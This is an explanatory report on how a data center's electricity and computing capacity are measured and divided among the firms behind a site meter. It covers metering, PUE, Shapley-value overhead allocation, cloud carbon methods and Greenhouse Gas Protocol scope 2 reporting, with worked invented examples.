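# Attributing data center electricity and compute: the metered site or the firms that use it

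## The meter, the building and the firms inside it

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Most get their electricity from a utility, the company that runs the local grid. The electricity enters at the service point, where the grid connects to the premises and the utility meters and bills supply. The utility's meter there (on a large site, a group of meters) is the site meter. It records all the grid electricity that enters, but not who used it or why.

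There is often more than one firm behind that meter. The landowner may not run the building, the firm that runs the building may not own the chips, and the firm whose AI model runs on the chips may only rent them. Any of these firms can leave while the connection and the meter remain. This raises two questions that are easily confused: which firm a site's electricity and computing capacity should count against, and which firm in the chain a tax or rule should apply to.

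### From the grid to an AI answer

An invented site makes the links easier to see. It draws a steady 100 megawatts (MW) and has four equal computer halls.

The utility's only contract here is with the landlord, whom it bills once a month. It owns the meter and the wires up to the service point. It knows little beyond how much electricity the site took in each hour.

The landlord owns the land and the building, and leases the building to the operator, which runs it day to day. Under the lease, the landlord passes on the utility bill at cost and charges rent separately. The operator owns the cooling plant and the backup generators. It has also installed a submeter, a private meter behind the site meter, on each hall. The submeters show the operator how much electricity each hall uses, but not what the machines are doing.

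Two firms buy space from the operator. A bank keeps its own servers in one hall. A cloud company, which buys computers in bulk and rents them out, fills the other three halls with its own AI chips. The operator bills each firm for space and power. The cloud company knows which customers are renting which machines and how hard the chips are working.

One of those customers is an AI developer, which rents the chips in two of the three halls and owns nothing on the site. Its invoice lists chips and hours, not megawatt-hours. But it is the first firm in the chain that knows whether a given chip was used to train a new model or to answer questions. The last firm in the chain is an insurer that pays the developer a fee for each use of the model. When a clerk there asks the model to summarize a claim, the clerk can't tell which building the answer came from.

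So firms further down the chain know less about the electricity, and those further up know less about what it is used for. In *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, a brief from the US policy group ARI, Jessica Maksimov writes that utilities and grid operators can track a facility's total load but cannot see how much of it goes to computing and how much to cooling. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips much as the invented cloud company does, tells investors in its *2025 Annual Report* that it leases or licenses its existing data center space, does not control how those facilities run, and depends on their providers for utilities information. Bishop and Kuschel (2026) write in *Data Center Lease Considerations* that data center tenants often do not want the public to know who they are.

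The chain of firms at the Abilene, Texas, campus is about as long as the one in the invented example. The utility is AEP Texas. The developer Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure but has no other role, according to *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025). Crusoe built eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI*, an entry in Baxtel's data center directory. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large sites through satellite images and permits, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

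None of this shows who pays AEP Texas, which depends on the leases. Sources also disagree about who the operator is. Baxtel lists OpenAI under "Operated by" but writes in the same entry that Oracle runs the capacity, while Epoch AI treats Oracle as the chip owner and not the facility operator. The campus also has a gas power plant. The site meter will not record any electricity the plant supplies to the buildings, because this self-supplied electricity does not pass through a utility.

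### Four ways to occupy a site

In the simplest arrangement, one firm owns the building and the chips and uses them itself. It signs the utility contract, pays the bill and knows what the electricity was used for. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which sets reporting rules for data centers in the European Union, has a category close to this, the "enterprise data centre", which an enterprise operates solely for its own computing needs. The definition doesn't require the enterprise to own the building, so a leased one could qualify.

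Under a whole-building lease, the landlord owns the building and the tenant uses it. Either may deal with the utility, so Bishop and Kuschel advise that the lease may have to say which of them negotiates the connection and the electricity rates. They also describe three ways to split the running of the site. The landlord may maintain everything except the tenant's own property, maintain only the structure, building systems and common areas, or hand over the shell and leave nearly everything to the tenant. According to Compute Law Blog, the largest tenants usually sign "triple net" leases, under which they pay all utilities, property tax, insurance and maintenance. The blog is anonymous, so it is weak evidence for what is usual.

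Anthropic's deal with the developer TeraWulf is a recent example of the type. Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic* reports about $19 billion in rent over 20 years for a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, with about 401 MW for computing equipment. Spread evenly, that is roughly $197 per kilowatt per month. Rent per kilowatt is a natural measure because data center landlords often price by the power they commit to deliver rather than by floor area, as Torys' *Watt’s the difference* (2026) explains. Other TeraWulf projects involve more companies. Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* describes sites where the tenant is Fluidstack, a cloud company, and Google backs part of Fluidstack's commitments. Google thus supports the financing but need not use any of the electricity.

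In colocation, several firms place their own computers in a building that another firm runs. The bank in the invented site does this. The operator (or its landlord) normally pays the utility and recovers the money from the occupants in ways that vary. Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* (2026) advises negotiators to settle whether the bill follows reserved capacity or actual use. Under the first method, a firm that reserves 10 MW and uses 4 MW is billed for 10 MW, so the amount billed doesn't show how much it used.

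In the last arrangement, the customer rents chips or uses a cloud service and owns no hardware. The EU regulation's term for this is "co-hosting". The price of computing includes the electricity. CoreWeave sells most of its capacity on multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays for a set amount whether or not it uses it. A customer's payments may therefore be a poor measure of the electricity its work consumed.

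| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who pays the utility | How the chips' user pays for electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-owned and self-used | The user | The user | Directly |
| Whole-building lease | Usually the tenant | Tenant or landlord, depending on the lease | Utility bill, or a charge from the landlord |
| Colocation | Each occupant owns its own | Usually the operator or its landlord | Invoice for reserved capacity or for use |
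| Rented chips or cloud service | Cloud company | Whoever holds the utility contract where the chips sit | Inside the price of computing |

A single site can combine these arrangements in layers. The invented site has a whole-building lease at the top, colocation in the middle and a cloud service at the bottom, so all three descriptions of it are correct.

### Power, energy and computing capacity

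Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and engineers measure it in megawatts. Energy is the amount it uses over time, in megawatt-hours (MWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so the invented site's steady 100 MW comes to

100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh.

At a hypothetical price of $60 per MWh, the landlord's energy charges for the year would be about $52.6 million. If the site ran at 100 MW for half the year and stood idle for the rest, its peak would be the same, but it would use 438,000 MWh.

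Contracted capacity is the maximum power the utility has agreed to supply at the connection, whether or not anyone uses it. In the invented case, it is 125 MW. Actual draw can be much lower. Bisnow, a property news outlet, reported that Northern Virginia's data centers had an allocation of roughly 2,000 MW in about 2022 and had never used more than about 1,200 MW. That figure predates most of the AI building boom, but Epoch AI still puts average consumption at large AI sites at 60–80% of capacity. Multiplying contracted capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year will therefore overstate the energy used, by a quarter in the invented case.

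Firms also use "contracted" for other kinds of commitments. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had over 850 MW of active power and about 3,100 MW of what it calls contracted power capacity, most of which it expects to deploy in later years. The larger figure therefore doesn't measure what its present sites may draw from the grid.

IT load is the power that servers, storage and network equipment draw, excluding cooling and electrical losses. In the EU regulation, "installed information technology power demand" is the sum of the nominal power demand of the equipment in the computer rooms, and "rated information technology load" is the most that the building's power and cooling systems can support. Neither is a reading of what the equipment draws on a given day. In the invented site, the building can support 100 MW of IT load, and the machines draw 80 MW.

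Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, links IT load to the whole site. It is total energy divided by the energy the IT equipment uses:

PUE = 876,000 MWh ÷ 700,800 MWh = 1.25.

For every 100 units that reach the computers, then, the site spends another 25 on cooling, conversion losses, lighting and so on. A site with as much overhead as IT energy has a PUE of 2.0, which is the example in The Green Grid's *PUE*, a glossary entry from the industry body that devised the measure. Torys' lawyers write that cooling can take close to half of a data center's energy, which would imply a PUE of about 2 or more. That is a poor guide to the big AI sites. Across the 96 that Epoch AI covers, total facility power is 20–50% above IT power, so overhead takes a third of the total at most. (Epoch AI is comparing capacities, whereas PUE compares energy, normally over a year. The two ratios should be near each other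 but need not match.)

A PUE is only as accurate as the total energy figure in its numerator. The EU method counts fuels and backup generation as well as grid electricity, so a site with its own gas turbines can have a total far above its site meter reading. Maksimov gives the example of xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, where the company ran gas turbines before the full grid connection was ready. The public learned of their scale from flyovers that civil society groups had paid for. ISO (2026), the international standards body, revised its PUE standard in January and changed the rules for on-site generation, mixed-use buildings and energy that a site cannot measure.

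The invented site's actual total draw and the IT load its building could support are now both 100 MW. The phrase "a 100 MW data center" in a press release might refer to either.

Computing capacity is a separate quantity that no meter records. It is often expressed in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given mix of chips. Power indicates computing capacity only roughly because chips differ in how much they provide per watt. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has more IT power than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,037 MW against 946 MW) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100e against 1,112,000).

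### Why one count does not serve every purpose

Suppose three firms at the invented site each report the electricity used for their business. The landlord reports the whole 876,000 MWh. The cloud company has three of the four halls and reports 657,000 MWh, and the AI developer has two halls and reports 438,000 MWh. Each figure is defensible, but together they add up to 1,971,000 MWh, which is 2.25 times the metered amount. Calculating a total by firm therefore requires a rule about which firm to count, and the right rule depends on what the total is for.

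A grid planner can mostly ignore the firms, because the wires must carry the load at the service point, and that load remains if the developer leaves and a rival moves in. The Belfer Center's *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid* describes planners' worries about who pays for upgrades and who is left with the cost if a utility builds for demand that never arrives. In July 2024, a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia made 60 data centers disconnect at once, leaving the grid with a sudden surplus of 1,500 MW. The size and location of that load mattered to the people balancing the grid, regardless of whose computing was behind it. The occupant still matters somewhat, since different kinds of computing make demand rise and fall differently, but the planner's unit is the site.

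The site meter gives a tax collector a number that is easy to check and a firm that is easy to find. At $1 per MWh, the utility could add $876,000 a year to the landlord's bill. But if the legislature meant to tax AI, it has also taxed the bank, whose hall accounts for a quarter of the electricity. The landlord has the legal duty to pay the tax (statutory liability), but that does not determine who bears the cost (incidence). Under this lease, the landlord passes the charge on to its tenants. If it had agreed to supply power at a fixed rate, it might have to absorb the tax until the lease expired.

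For AI oversight, the site can be the wrong unit. Suppose a rule covers any firm that uses more than 100 MW of IT load. The developer uses 40 MW at this site and 35 MW at each of two others, for a total of 110 MW, so the rule covers it. If the threshold applied to each site's IT load instead, this site would fall below it at 80 MW. A 120 MW colocation building full of banks and retailers would be covered, even though nobody inside is training a model. Some frontier AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of the chips they use, so a regulator that looks for them by starting from the meter may identify the landlord instead.

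## Measuring a site's electricity and dividing it among occupants

To divide a site's electricity among the firms inside, an analyst first needs the right total, and the reading on the site meter is often not it. A campus may have several utility meters, its own gas turbines and a neighbor that takes power from the operator's side of the meter. The calculation has three lines:

site total = grid electricity + self-supplied electricity − electricity passed to others

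overhead = site total − IT energy of all occupants

occupant's total = its own IT energy + its share of the overhead

Meters can measure nearly everything needed to divide a site's electricity among its occupants, except how much of the electricity used by shared equipment belongs to each. For example, two occupants who share a chiller can agree on every reading and still disagree about how to divide its electricity between them.

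### From the site boundary to the submeters

Consider an invented campus on a single day. Its two utility meters record 1,500 MWh and 900 MWh. Gas turbines on the site deliver another 400 MWh, and the operator passes 100 MWh to a warehouse next door. The data center's total is therefore

1,500 + 900 + 400 − 100 = 2,700 MWh.

The submeters recorded 2,160 MWh of use by the occupants' computers, so the overhead is 540 MWh and the PUE is 1.25. An analyst who relied on the utility meters alone would get a total of 2,400 MWh and a PUE of 1.11. The site would look more efficient than it is, even though the two mistakes, leaving out the turbines and not deducting the warehouse, partly cancel out.

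The first step is to set the site's boundary, which determines which meters to read. For a building that is only a data center, the Data Center Metrics Task Force, which wrote measurement recommendations for the industry, counts all energy sources at the point where the utility hands over supply. For a mixed-use building, it counts the energy needed to run the data center, including its cooling, lighting and support equipment. This is harder to measure because one chiller may cool both the servers and the offices upstairs. The EU's reporting rules address a similar problem with floor area. When equipment also serves the rest of the building, the European Commission counts a percentage of the equipment's floor area that reflects the computer rooms' rated power demand. An analyst could split the chiller's electricity the same way, but this would assign too much to a half-empty computer room,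 because its rated demand is the same as when it is full.

Adding up the utility meters sounds trivial, but it is easy to miss one or to count one twice, as happens when a building's meter sits downstream of a campus meter. Billing periods may also end on different days. (Whether several meters count as one site for a tax is a legal matter, for which Virginia has its own rule.)

When a site generates its own electricity, the generator's output is a better figure to divide among occupants than the energy in its fuel. A turbine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns 1,000 MWh of gas to deliver 400 MWh, so the occupants would divide 400 MWh. The EU method counts the fuel, which makes sense for measuring resource use. Over short periods, the calculation also needs to account for batteries, which may charge on one day and discharge on the next.

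Outsiders usually have none of these readings. Maksimov points out in *Information Is Power* that US operators face no standard requirement to report a site's consumption; they give the utility a peak demand figure during the connection process. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, therefore had to estimate consumption from capacity. They multiplied the capacity of 403 large US sites by an assumed average load. The result was 68 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh each) a year at 48% of capacity, and almost half as much again, 99 TWh, at 70%.

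A submeter's reading depends on where it is installed. The Task Force recommends that operators measure IT energy at least at the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery-backed equipment that keeps the computers running during an outage, and preferably at the computers themselves. If a site uses 100 MWh and delivers 80 MWh at the UPS output, and 2% of that 80 MWh is lost as heat before it reaches the computers, the site's PUE is 1.25 measured at the UPS output and 1.28 measured at the computers. Two occupants with submeters at different points will therefore not have comparable bills.

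A small submeter error also causes a larger percentage error in the overhead, because overhead is calculated by subtracting IT energy from the site's total. If the submeters on that site read 1% low, they miss 0.8 MWh of IT energy. The overhead then appears to be 20.8 MWh instead of 20, an error of 4%, and the occupants share the cost of electricity that individual occupants used for computing.

### What the overhead consists of

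Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Data Center Metering and Resource Guide* (2017) counts the computers, UPS, transformers, generators, batteries, distribution losses and cooling system in a site's total electricity use. Maksimov puts the computers' share at 60–95%, which leaves 5–40% for overhead and corresponds to a PUE between about 1.05 and 1.67.

Some of it depends on how hard the computers work, and some does not. Islam and Ren, in *A New Perspective on Energy Accounting in Multi-Tenant Data Centers*, give a loss curve from measurements of a real UPS. With x as the load and everything expressed as a fraction of full capacity, the loss is

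0.03455x² + 0.00959x + 0.03234.

A 1 MW unit at 40% load loses about 42 kilowatts (kW). Of that, 32 kW is the constant term, which the unit loses whenever it is switched on, even with no computers running. Low loads like this are common because operators install duplicate equipment in case one unit fails.

An idle machine in an occupant's own hall draws power through that occupant's submeter, so its electricity is already attributed to them. An empty hall uses no IT energy, but its lights, fans and UPS may still be on. That electricity is counted as overhead and, since the hall has no occupant, has to be assigned to someone else.

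### Three formulas and two tenants

Suppose Tenant A uses 50 MWh of IT energy and Tenant B uses 30 MWh. The overhead is a fixed 12 MWh plus 0.1 MWh for each MWh of IT energy, or 12 + 8 = 20 MWh. The site has no turbines and sends no electricity to neighbors, so the meter reads 100 MWh.

The usual method is to divide overhead in proportion to IT energy:

occupant's overhead = total overhead × its IT energy ÷ all IT energy.

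If a site uses 100 MWh and submeters record 50 MWh for occupant A and 30 MWh for occupant B, the remaining 20 MWh can be divided in proportion to those readings. A gets 20 × 50 ÷ 80 = 12.5 MWh, for a total of 62.5 MWh, and B gets 7.5 MWh, for a total of 37.5 MWh. The method needs only the submeter readings and the site's total.

Some operators use reserved capacity instead:

occupant's overhead = total overhead × its reserved capacity ÷ all reserved capacity.

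If A and B have reserved equal amounts of power, each is assigned 10 MWh of overhead, which brings A's total to 60 MWh and B's to 40 MWh. B's share includes overhead for capacity it reserved but does not use. This is arguably fair, since the operator had to build cooling for that capacity.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, assigns each firm the average overhead it adds across every possible order of arrival. The method averages because the amount a firm adds depends on which firms are already there. If A arrives first, it adds 17 MWh (the fixed 12 plus 5 of its own), and B then adds 3. If B arrives first, it adds 15 MWh (the fixed 12 plus 3 of its own), and A then adds 5. A's average is (17 + 5) ÷ 2 = 11 MWh, and B's is (3 + 15) ÷ 2 = 9 MWh. With overhead included, the totals are 61 MWh for A and 39 MWh for B.

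For n occupants the formula is

occupant i's overhead = the sum, over every group S of the other occupants, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [F(S and i) − F(S)],

where s is the number of firms in S, F(S) is the overhead the site would have with only those firms present, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the fraction of all arrival orders in which exactly that group got there before i.

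This formula, the Shapley value, is attractive because it is provably the only way to divide a shared cost that meets four reasonable-sounding conditions: the shares add up to the total; firms that add the same amount to every group get the same share; a firm that adds nothing gets nothing; and a firm's shares of separate costs add up to its share of the combined cost. The proportional method fails the second condition on the fixed 12 MWh. Whichever tenant arrives first adds all 12 MWh, so the two contribute equally, but the method assigns 7.5 MWh to A and 4.5 MWh to B.

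There are practical difficulties. Nobody can meter F(S) for firms that were not alone in the building, so it has to come from a model. The number of groups also doubles with each extra occupant, and Islam and Ren needed over 20 minutes of computing for 18 tenants. Their remedy was to approximate each piece of equipment with a quadratic curve, aP² + bP + c, where P is the total IT energy it serves. The Shapley formula then reduces to

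occupant i's overhead = its IT energy × (aP + b) + c ÷ n.

Each active firm gets an equal share of the fixed overhead and a proportional share of the rest. With a = 0, b = 0.1 and c = 12, A's overhead is 50 × 0.1 + 12 ÷ 2 = 11 MWh, as before.

The split depends on what the formula counts as a firm. Islam and Ren mention in a footnote that one tenant in their model typically means one rack of servers, so a large tenant counts several times. Suppose A has five racks, B has three, and each rack uses 10 MWh. The fixed 12 MWh is then split eight ways, A's share of it is 7.5 MWh, and the totals become 62.5 MWh for A and 37.5 MWh for B, the same as under the proportional method. Much of the dispute between the two methods is therefore about whether to count firms or racks.

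### When one tenant leaves

If B moves out and A's computing stays the same, A still uses 50 MWh of IT energy and adds 5 MWh of variable overhead, but it is now assigned all 12 MWh of fixed overhead. A's total is therefore 67 MWh under both the proportional and Shapley methods.

| Method | A, with B present | B | A, after B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to IT energy | 62.5 | 37.5 | 67 |
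| Reserved capacity, equal reservations | 60 | 40 | 58.5 if B keeps its reservation, 67 if not |
| Shapley, counting firms | 61 | 39 | 67 |
| Shapley, counting racks | 62.5 | 37.5 | 67 |

An operator can avoid the jump by treating itself as the occupant of the empty space. It would take half of the fixed overhead, 6 MWh, and A would stay at 61. This seems the better rule where the operator controls whether the space gets a new tenant. It does mean that the figures for paying occupants no longer add up to the site meter, so the operator needs a line of its own in the accounts. (How to treat the months around such a handover is a separate problem.)

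### How far the simple methods are from Shapley

Researchers who test allocation methods mostly compare the results with the Shapley value, which is one way to define a fair division. The errors they report are therefore distances from that definition, and a 10% error does not necessarily mean that anything was measured incorrectly.

Islam and Ren simulated a month in a data center with 12 tenants, using power readings from real racks and published models of the cooling and electrical equipment. With chiller cooling, their shortcut came within 2% of the exact Shapley shares. It assigned large tenants less overhead than existing methods did, as expected when part of the cost is split equally. In a smaller two-day test, two tenants contributed equally to the losses of a UPS, but proportional allocation by monthly use, by short-term use and by reserved capacity each gave them unequal shares.

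Cooling is the hardest part to divide. *Real-Time Cooling Power Attribution for Co-Located Data Center Rooms with Distinct Temperatures*, by Wang, Le and colleagues, studies it separately, using a model in which each room has its own air handler and all rooms share a chiller and a cooling tower. The study gave up to 18 rooms random loads of 0 to 50 kW and compared ways of dividing the shared part. Splitting by IT load was off by as much as 19% on average across rooms, while a neural network trained on exact Shapley shares was off by 2.4%. A much simpler method calculates what the shared cooling would use if every room had the same load as the room in question, then divides by the number of rooms. It was off by 6%, and its shares need not add up to the metered total, which is awkward for billing.

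The 19% applies only to the shared cooling. If shared cooling makes up 15% of an occupant's electricity, the occupant's total is off by about 3%.

Wang and colleagues also found that heat leaking between rooms can distort how cooling power is divided among tenants, a problem that more meters would not solve. In a physical experiment, a room kept 12°C warmer than the surrounding building lost heat equal to 9% of its IT load through its enclosure. In a shared building, some of that heat enters the room next door, whose air handler uses more power to remove it, so even an accurate submeter can charge the wrong tenant. In simulations with 80 rooms, the metered power of the air handlers differed by up to 13% from what well-insulated rooms would have needed. A correction based on the temperature differences between rooms cut the error by more than half.

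### Customers who share machines

In a cloud, a submeter on a hall or rack can't show how much electricity each customer uses, because several customers may share a server. Cloud companies estimate each customer's share from software records of what ran where. They do this mainly to give customers carbon figures, which are calculated from electricity use.

Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* describes how Google divides its data centers' electricity among internal services (units of software such as a storage system). Google records each machine's power use every hour and separates the power used to run work from the power the machine would draw while idle. It divides the running power among services by their processor use, and the idle power by the computing resources each service has reserved, whether or not it uses them. It then assigns the energy used by cooling and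 lighting, along with electrical losses, to machines in proportion to their energy use. Some services exist only to support others, so Google reassigns their energy to the services they support, based on usage or, where usage records are insufficient, on internal cost.

An invented example shows how much the idle rule matters. A group of machines uses 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) idle and 40 kWh running, roughly the split Google has reported for its servers. A storage service has reserved a quarter of the resources but does three quarters of the processing, and a database service has the reverse. Storage gets a quarter of the idle electricity and three quarters of the rest, or 15 + 30 = 45 kWh, and the database gets 45 + 10 = 55 kWh. Adding 10 kWh of building overhead in the same proportion brings them to 49.5 and 60.5 kWh. If Google divided everything by processor use, storage would get three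 quarters of the total instead of less than half.

In the last steps, Google uses list prices to divide a service's footprint among its products and each product's footprint among its customers. If the database service sells equal numbers of a $1 unit and a $3 unit in one location, the $3 product gets three quarters of the footprint. A customer who buys a tenth of the $3 units gets a tenth of that, about 4.5 kWh in the example. (Google converts electricity into emissions before this stage, but within one location the proportions are much the same.) With this method, a product with a high profit margin will appear to use more energy than it does, though price may be a sensible stand-in where nobody can measure the electricity behind each product. Google notes that no third party has verified the customer-level figures. Customers can see the underlying energy data only through a private preview.

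Other methods treat idle power differently. *FaasMeter* (2024), a system for measuring serverless functions (small programs that a cloud runs on demand), splits idle power equally among the functions active in a given interval, for the same reason that Islam and Ren split fixed overhead equally. In the example above, this rule would give each service 30 kWh of idle energy and make storage the larger user. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, allocates emissions from groups of servers to racks, then to services by their resource use, and then to customer accounts, according to its *Updated Carbon Methodology for the Amazon Web Services Customer Carbon Footprint Tool*. It assigns emissions from unused server capacity to all customers, according to a short AWS News summary of the change, *Updated Carbon Methodology for the AWS Customer Carbon Footprint Tool*. A customer's figure could therefore rise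 because other customers left, much as A's did.

A customer's reported footprint can also rise or fall because the provider changed its method. Google Cloud's *Release notes* (2026) record that reported emissions for its Kubernetes Engine fell from February 2024 after Google changed how it allocates costs internally. Reported emissions for Vertex AI, its AI platform, rose with the January 2026 data, when Google began to include previously unallocated emissions from running AI models. Amazon recalculated its 2025 data in April 2026, according to AWS's *Customer Carbon Footprint Tool release notes* (2026). Comparing a customer's footprint across years therefore requires checking which version of the method produced each number.

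*Fair-CO2* (Han, Kakadia and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of allocation by simulating 10,000 sets of 4 to 100 computing jobs that shared servers in pairs. A method modeled partly on Google's deviated from the Shapley value by 9.7% on average, and by about 31.7% for the worst-treated job in a set. (These figures are for carbon, including emissions from making the hardware, so they don't carry over directly to electricity.) The main cause was interference between jobs on the same server. In one pairing, a physics simulation took 87% longer than it would have alone, while the geometry program beside it took 39% longer. The simulation then occupied the machine for longer and was assigned more of the idle power, although its neighbor had caused much of the delay. The paper's own method, which uses past data on how jobs affect each other, cut the two deviations to 1.72% and 5.0%.

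With AI models, electricity use can be divided down to single requests. A chip usually handles several requests together in a batch, and a common approach is to split the batch's energy by tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on real chips in *JouleShare*. They took 80 groups of eight requests and measured the energy of every possible subset, 255 per group, under two ways of batching. From these 40,800 runs, they calculated exact Shapley shares. Splitting by tokens assigned roughly a quarter of the energy to the wrong requests. The figure was only about 5% for one set of chat requests, but about 46% for a set that mixed short and very long prompts. Counting tokens treats reading a prompt and writing an answer alike, and long prompts were assigned too much energy. A simple formula that counts the two separately reduced the error to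 about 6–9%. The models were small by current standards, and Luo and colleagues subtracted idle power first, so the results don't settle how to divide it.

### Choosing a method

For billing, the best method is usually the one the parties can predict and check. Fixed overhead is best divided by reserved capacity, because the operator must have the equipment ready whether or not the tenant uses it. The rest is best divided by metered IT energy. Energy shares are not always enough to divide the bill, because some utilities add a charge for the highest power draw in the billing period (Nasiriani et al., 2016, *On Fair Attribution of Costs Under Peak-Based Pricing to Cloud Tenants*). Suppose the two-tenant site has a $2,000 peak charge, and B was drawing 60% of the power when the peak occurred. B would pay $750 if the charge were divided by energy use, of which B's share is 37.5%, and $1,200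 if it were divided by power draw at the peak.

Comparisons of efficiency should exclude the fixed overhead. When B left, A's total rose from 62.5 to 67 MWh and the site's PUE rose from 1.25 to 1.34, although A was no less efficient than before. A's IT energy of 50 MWh, or the 55 MWh that includes the overhead it directly causes, is a steadier basis for comparison. Neither figure measures how much useful work A's computers do with the electricity, so that work has to be measured separately.

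A tax that divides a site's electricity among its occupants needs shares that add up to the metered total and that an auditor can recompute. Proportional allocation by submetered IT energy meets both requirements with a handful of readings, and firms can't change their combined share by splitting or merging. The Shapley method needs a model of the cooling plant, which taxpayers would have good reason to dispute. If it treats each firm as a separate participant, its shares also depend on company structure. If A split its 50 MWh equally between two subsidiaries, the fixed 12 MWh would be divided three ways instead of two. A's group would go from 61 to 63 MWh and B from 39 to 37, although nothing in the building had changed. Two tenants who merged would also lower their combined share.

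There is still a serious case for the Shapley value, since it is the only method that satisfies its four conditions. But someone has to accept those conditions and decide who counts as a participant, and meter readings can't settle either question. The site needs the fixed 12 MWh if either A or B is present, so no physical fact determines whose it is. In the two-tenant example, the choice of method changes A's total by at most 2.5 MWh, while B's departure raises it by 4.5 to 7 MWh, unless the site divides overhead by reserved capacity and B keeps its reservation. A lease or tax rule that specifies the formula but not who is assigned an empty hall's overhead leaves the larger of these two changes unaddressed.

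## Deciding which company reports the electricity

A company that knows how much of a site's electricity it used still has to decide whether to report that electricity as its own. Virtually every major organization uses the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, according to the sustainability news site Trellis. The protocol is a set of emissions accounting rules developed by the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Companies calculate emissions from the electricity they count as their own, so the rules also determine which company reports the electricity.

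The Protocol sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 comes from fuel the company burns itself, for example in gas turbines on its site. Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity it buys and uses. Scope 3 covers everything else, from suppliers to customers. The Protocol's Corporate Standard requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 but leaves scope 3 optional, so the main total usually covers only the first two. One company's scope 2 often overlaps with another's scope 3 by design. Problems arise when two companies count the same megawatt-hour in scope 2, or when neither does.

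### Landlords and tenants

The Corporate Standard lets a company choose how to draw its boundary. Under the financial control approach, it counts operations whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit. Under operational control, it counts operations where it has full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies. (A company can also count each operation in proportion to its ownership, which for leases works much like financial control.)

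An appendix to the standard applies these tests to leased property. A lease that passes nearly all the risks and rewards of ownership to the tenant is a finance lease, and the tenant reports the electricity in scope 2 under either approach. Under an operating lease, which is an ordinary rental, the landlord has financial control and the tenant normally has operational control.

Suppose a tenant rents a whole building under an operating lease and the building uses 100,000 MWh a year. The amount that ends up in the two companies' scope 2 figures depends on which approach each has chosen:

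| | Tenant uses operational control | Tenant uses financial control |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord uses operational control | 100,000 MWh (tenant) | 0 |
| Landlord uses financial control | 200,000 MWh (both) | 100,000 MWh (landlord) |

All four results follow the rules. In the case that gives zero, each company treats the electricity as the other's and puts it in scope 3, if it reports scope 3 at all. A researcher who adds up company reports could therefore miss all of the building's electricity or count it twice.

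The lease test has also become outdated. Since 2019, tenants that follow international accounting standards have recorded most leases the same way, without sorting them into finance and operating leases. US accounting rules still require the distinction, so two tenants with identical leases may have to start from different financial records.

### The colocation hall

In the invented 100 MW site, the bank's hall accounts for 219,000 MWh a year, made up of 175,200 MWh for its servers and 43,800 MWh for its share of the overhead. The bank chooses the servers and decides when they run, while the operator controls the cooling and backup power. Neither has full authority over the hall, so the operational control test doesn't clearly determine which of them should report the electricity.

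| How the two companies apply the test | Operator's scope 2 (MWh) | Bank's scope 2 (MWh) | Sum (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator counts the whole hall | 219,000 | 0 | 219,000 |
| Bank counts the whole hall | 0 | 219,000 | 219,000 |
| Each counts the equipment it runs | 43,800 | 175,200 | 219,000 |
| Operator counts the hall, bank counts its servers | 219,000 | 175,200 | 394,200 |
| Each assigns the hall to the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

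Having each company report the electricity used by the equipment it runs seems to fit the idea of control best, and the submeters make this practical. But it only works if both companies use this method, and they may never have discussed it.

Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, has reported all the electricity used in its buildings, including by customers' equipment, in its own scope 2. Apple, which runs its own data centers and also rents colocation space, has included its share of the colocation buildings' energy in its company-wide renewable energy goals. If a tenant with Apple's policy rented a hall from an operator with Equinix's, both companies' renewable energy figures would include the hall's electricity.

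Outsiders can rarely correct for this, because most companies publish a single electricity total. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of thirteen major operators of AI data centers, in which only Meta and Apple regularly reported data center electricity separately from the rest of their business. Amazon's total could include its warehouses and grocery stores.

Emissions figures are an even poorer guide to electricity use. Companies can calculate scope 2 emissions from the local grid's average emissions or from the electricity contracts and certificates they have bought. Under the second method, a company with enough renewable certificates can report almost no scope 2 emissions, however much electricity it uses. *Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) points out that certificates usually match consumption over a whole year, while a data center may draw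 on fossil generation in many hours of that year. Megawatt-hours are therefore a better basis for attributing electricity than reported emissions.

### Rented chips

The AI developer in the invented site rents the chips in two halls, which account for 438,000 MWh a year. Because the developer is buying a service, this electricity falls under its scope 3 on the usual reading. If its offices use 2,000 MWh a year and it leaves out scope 3, which is optional, its published total will cover less than half a percent of the electricity its business uses.

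A different contract for the same chips could reverse that. Accounting standards treat a contract as a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period of time. A developer that rents particular racks for three years and decides what they run may have a lease, and under the operational control approach it could report the racks' electricity in scope 2. A developer that rents by the hour from a shared pool would not have a lease. If the operator, the cloud company and the developer all claimed control, the two halls would add 1,314,000 MWh to their combined scope 2 figures, three times the amount the halls actually used.

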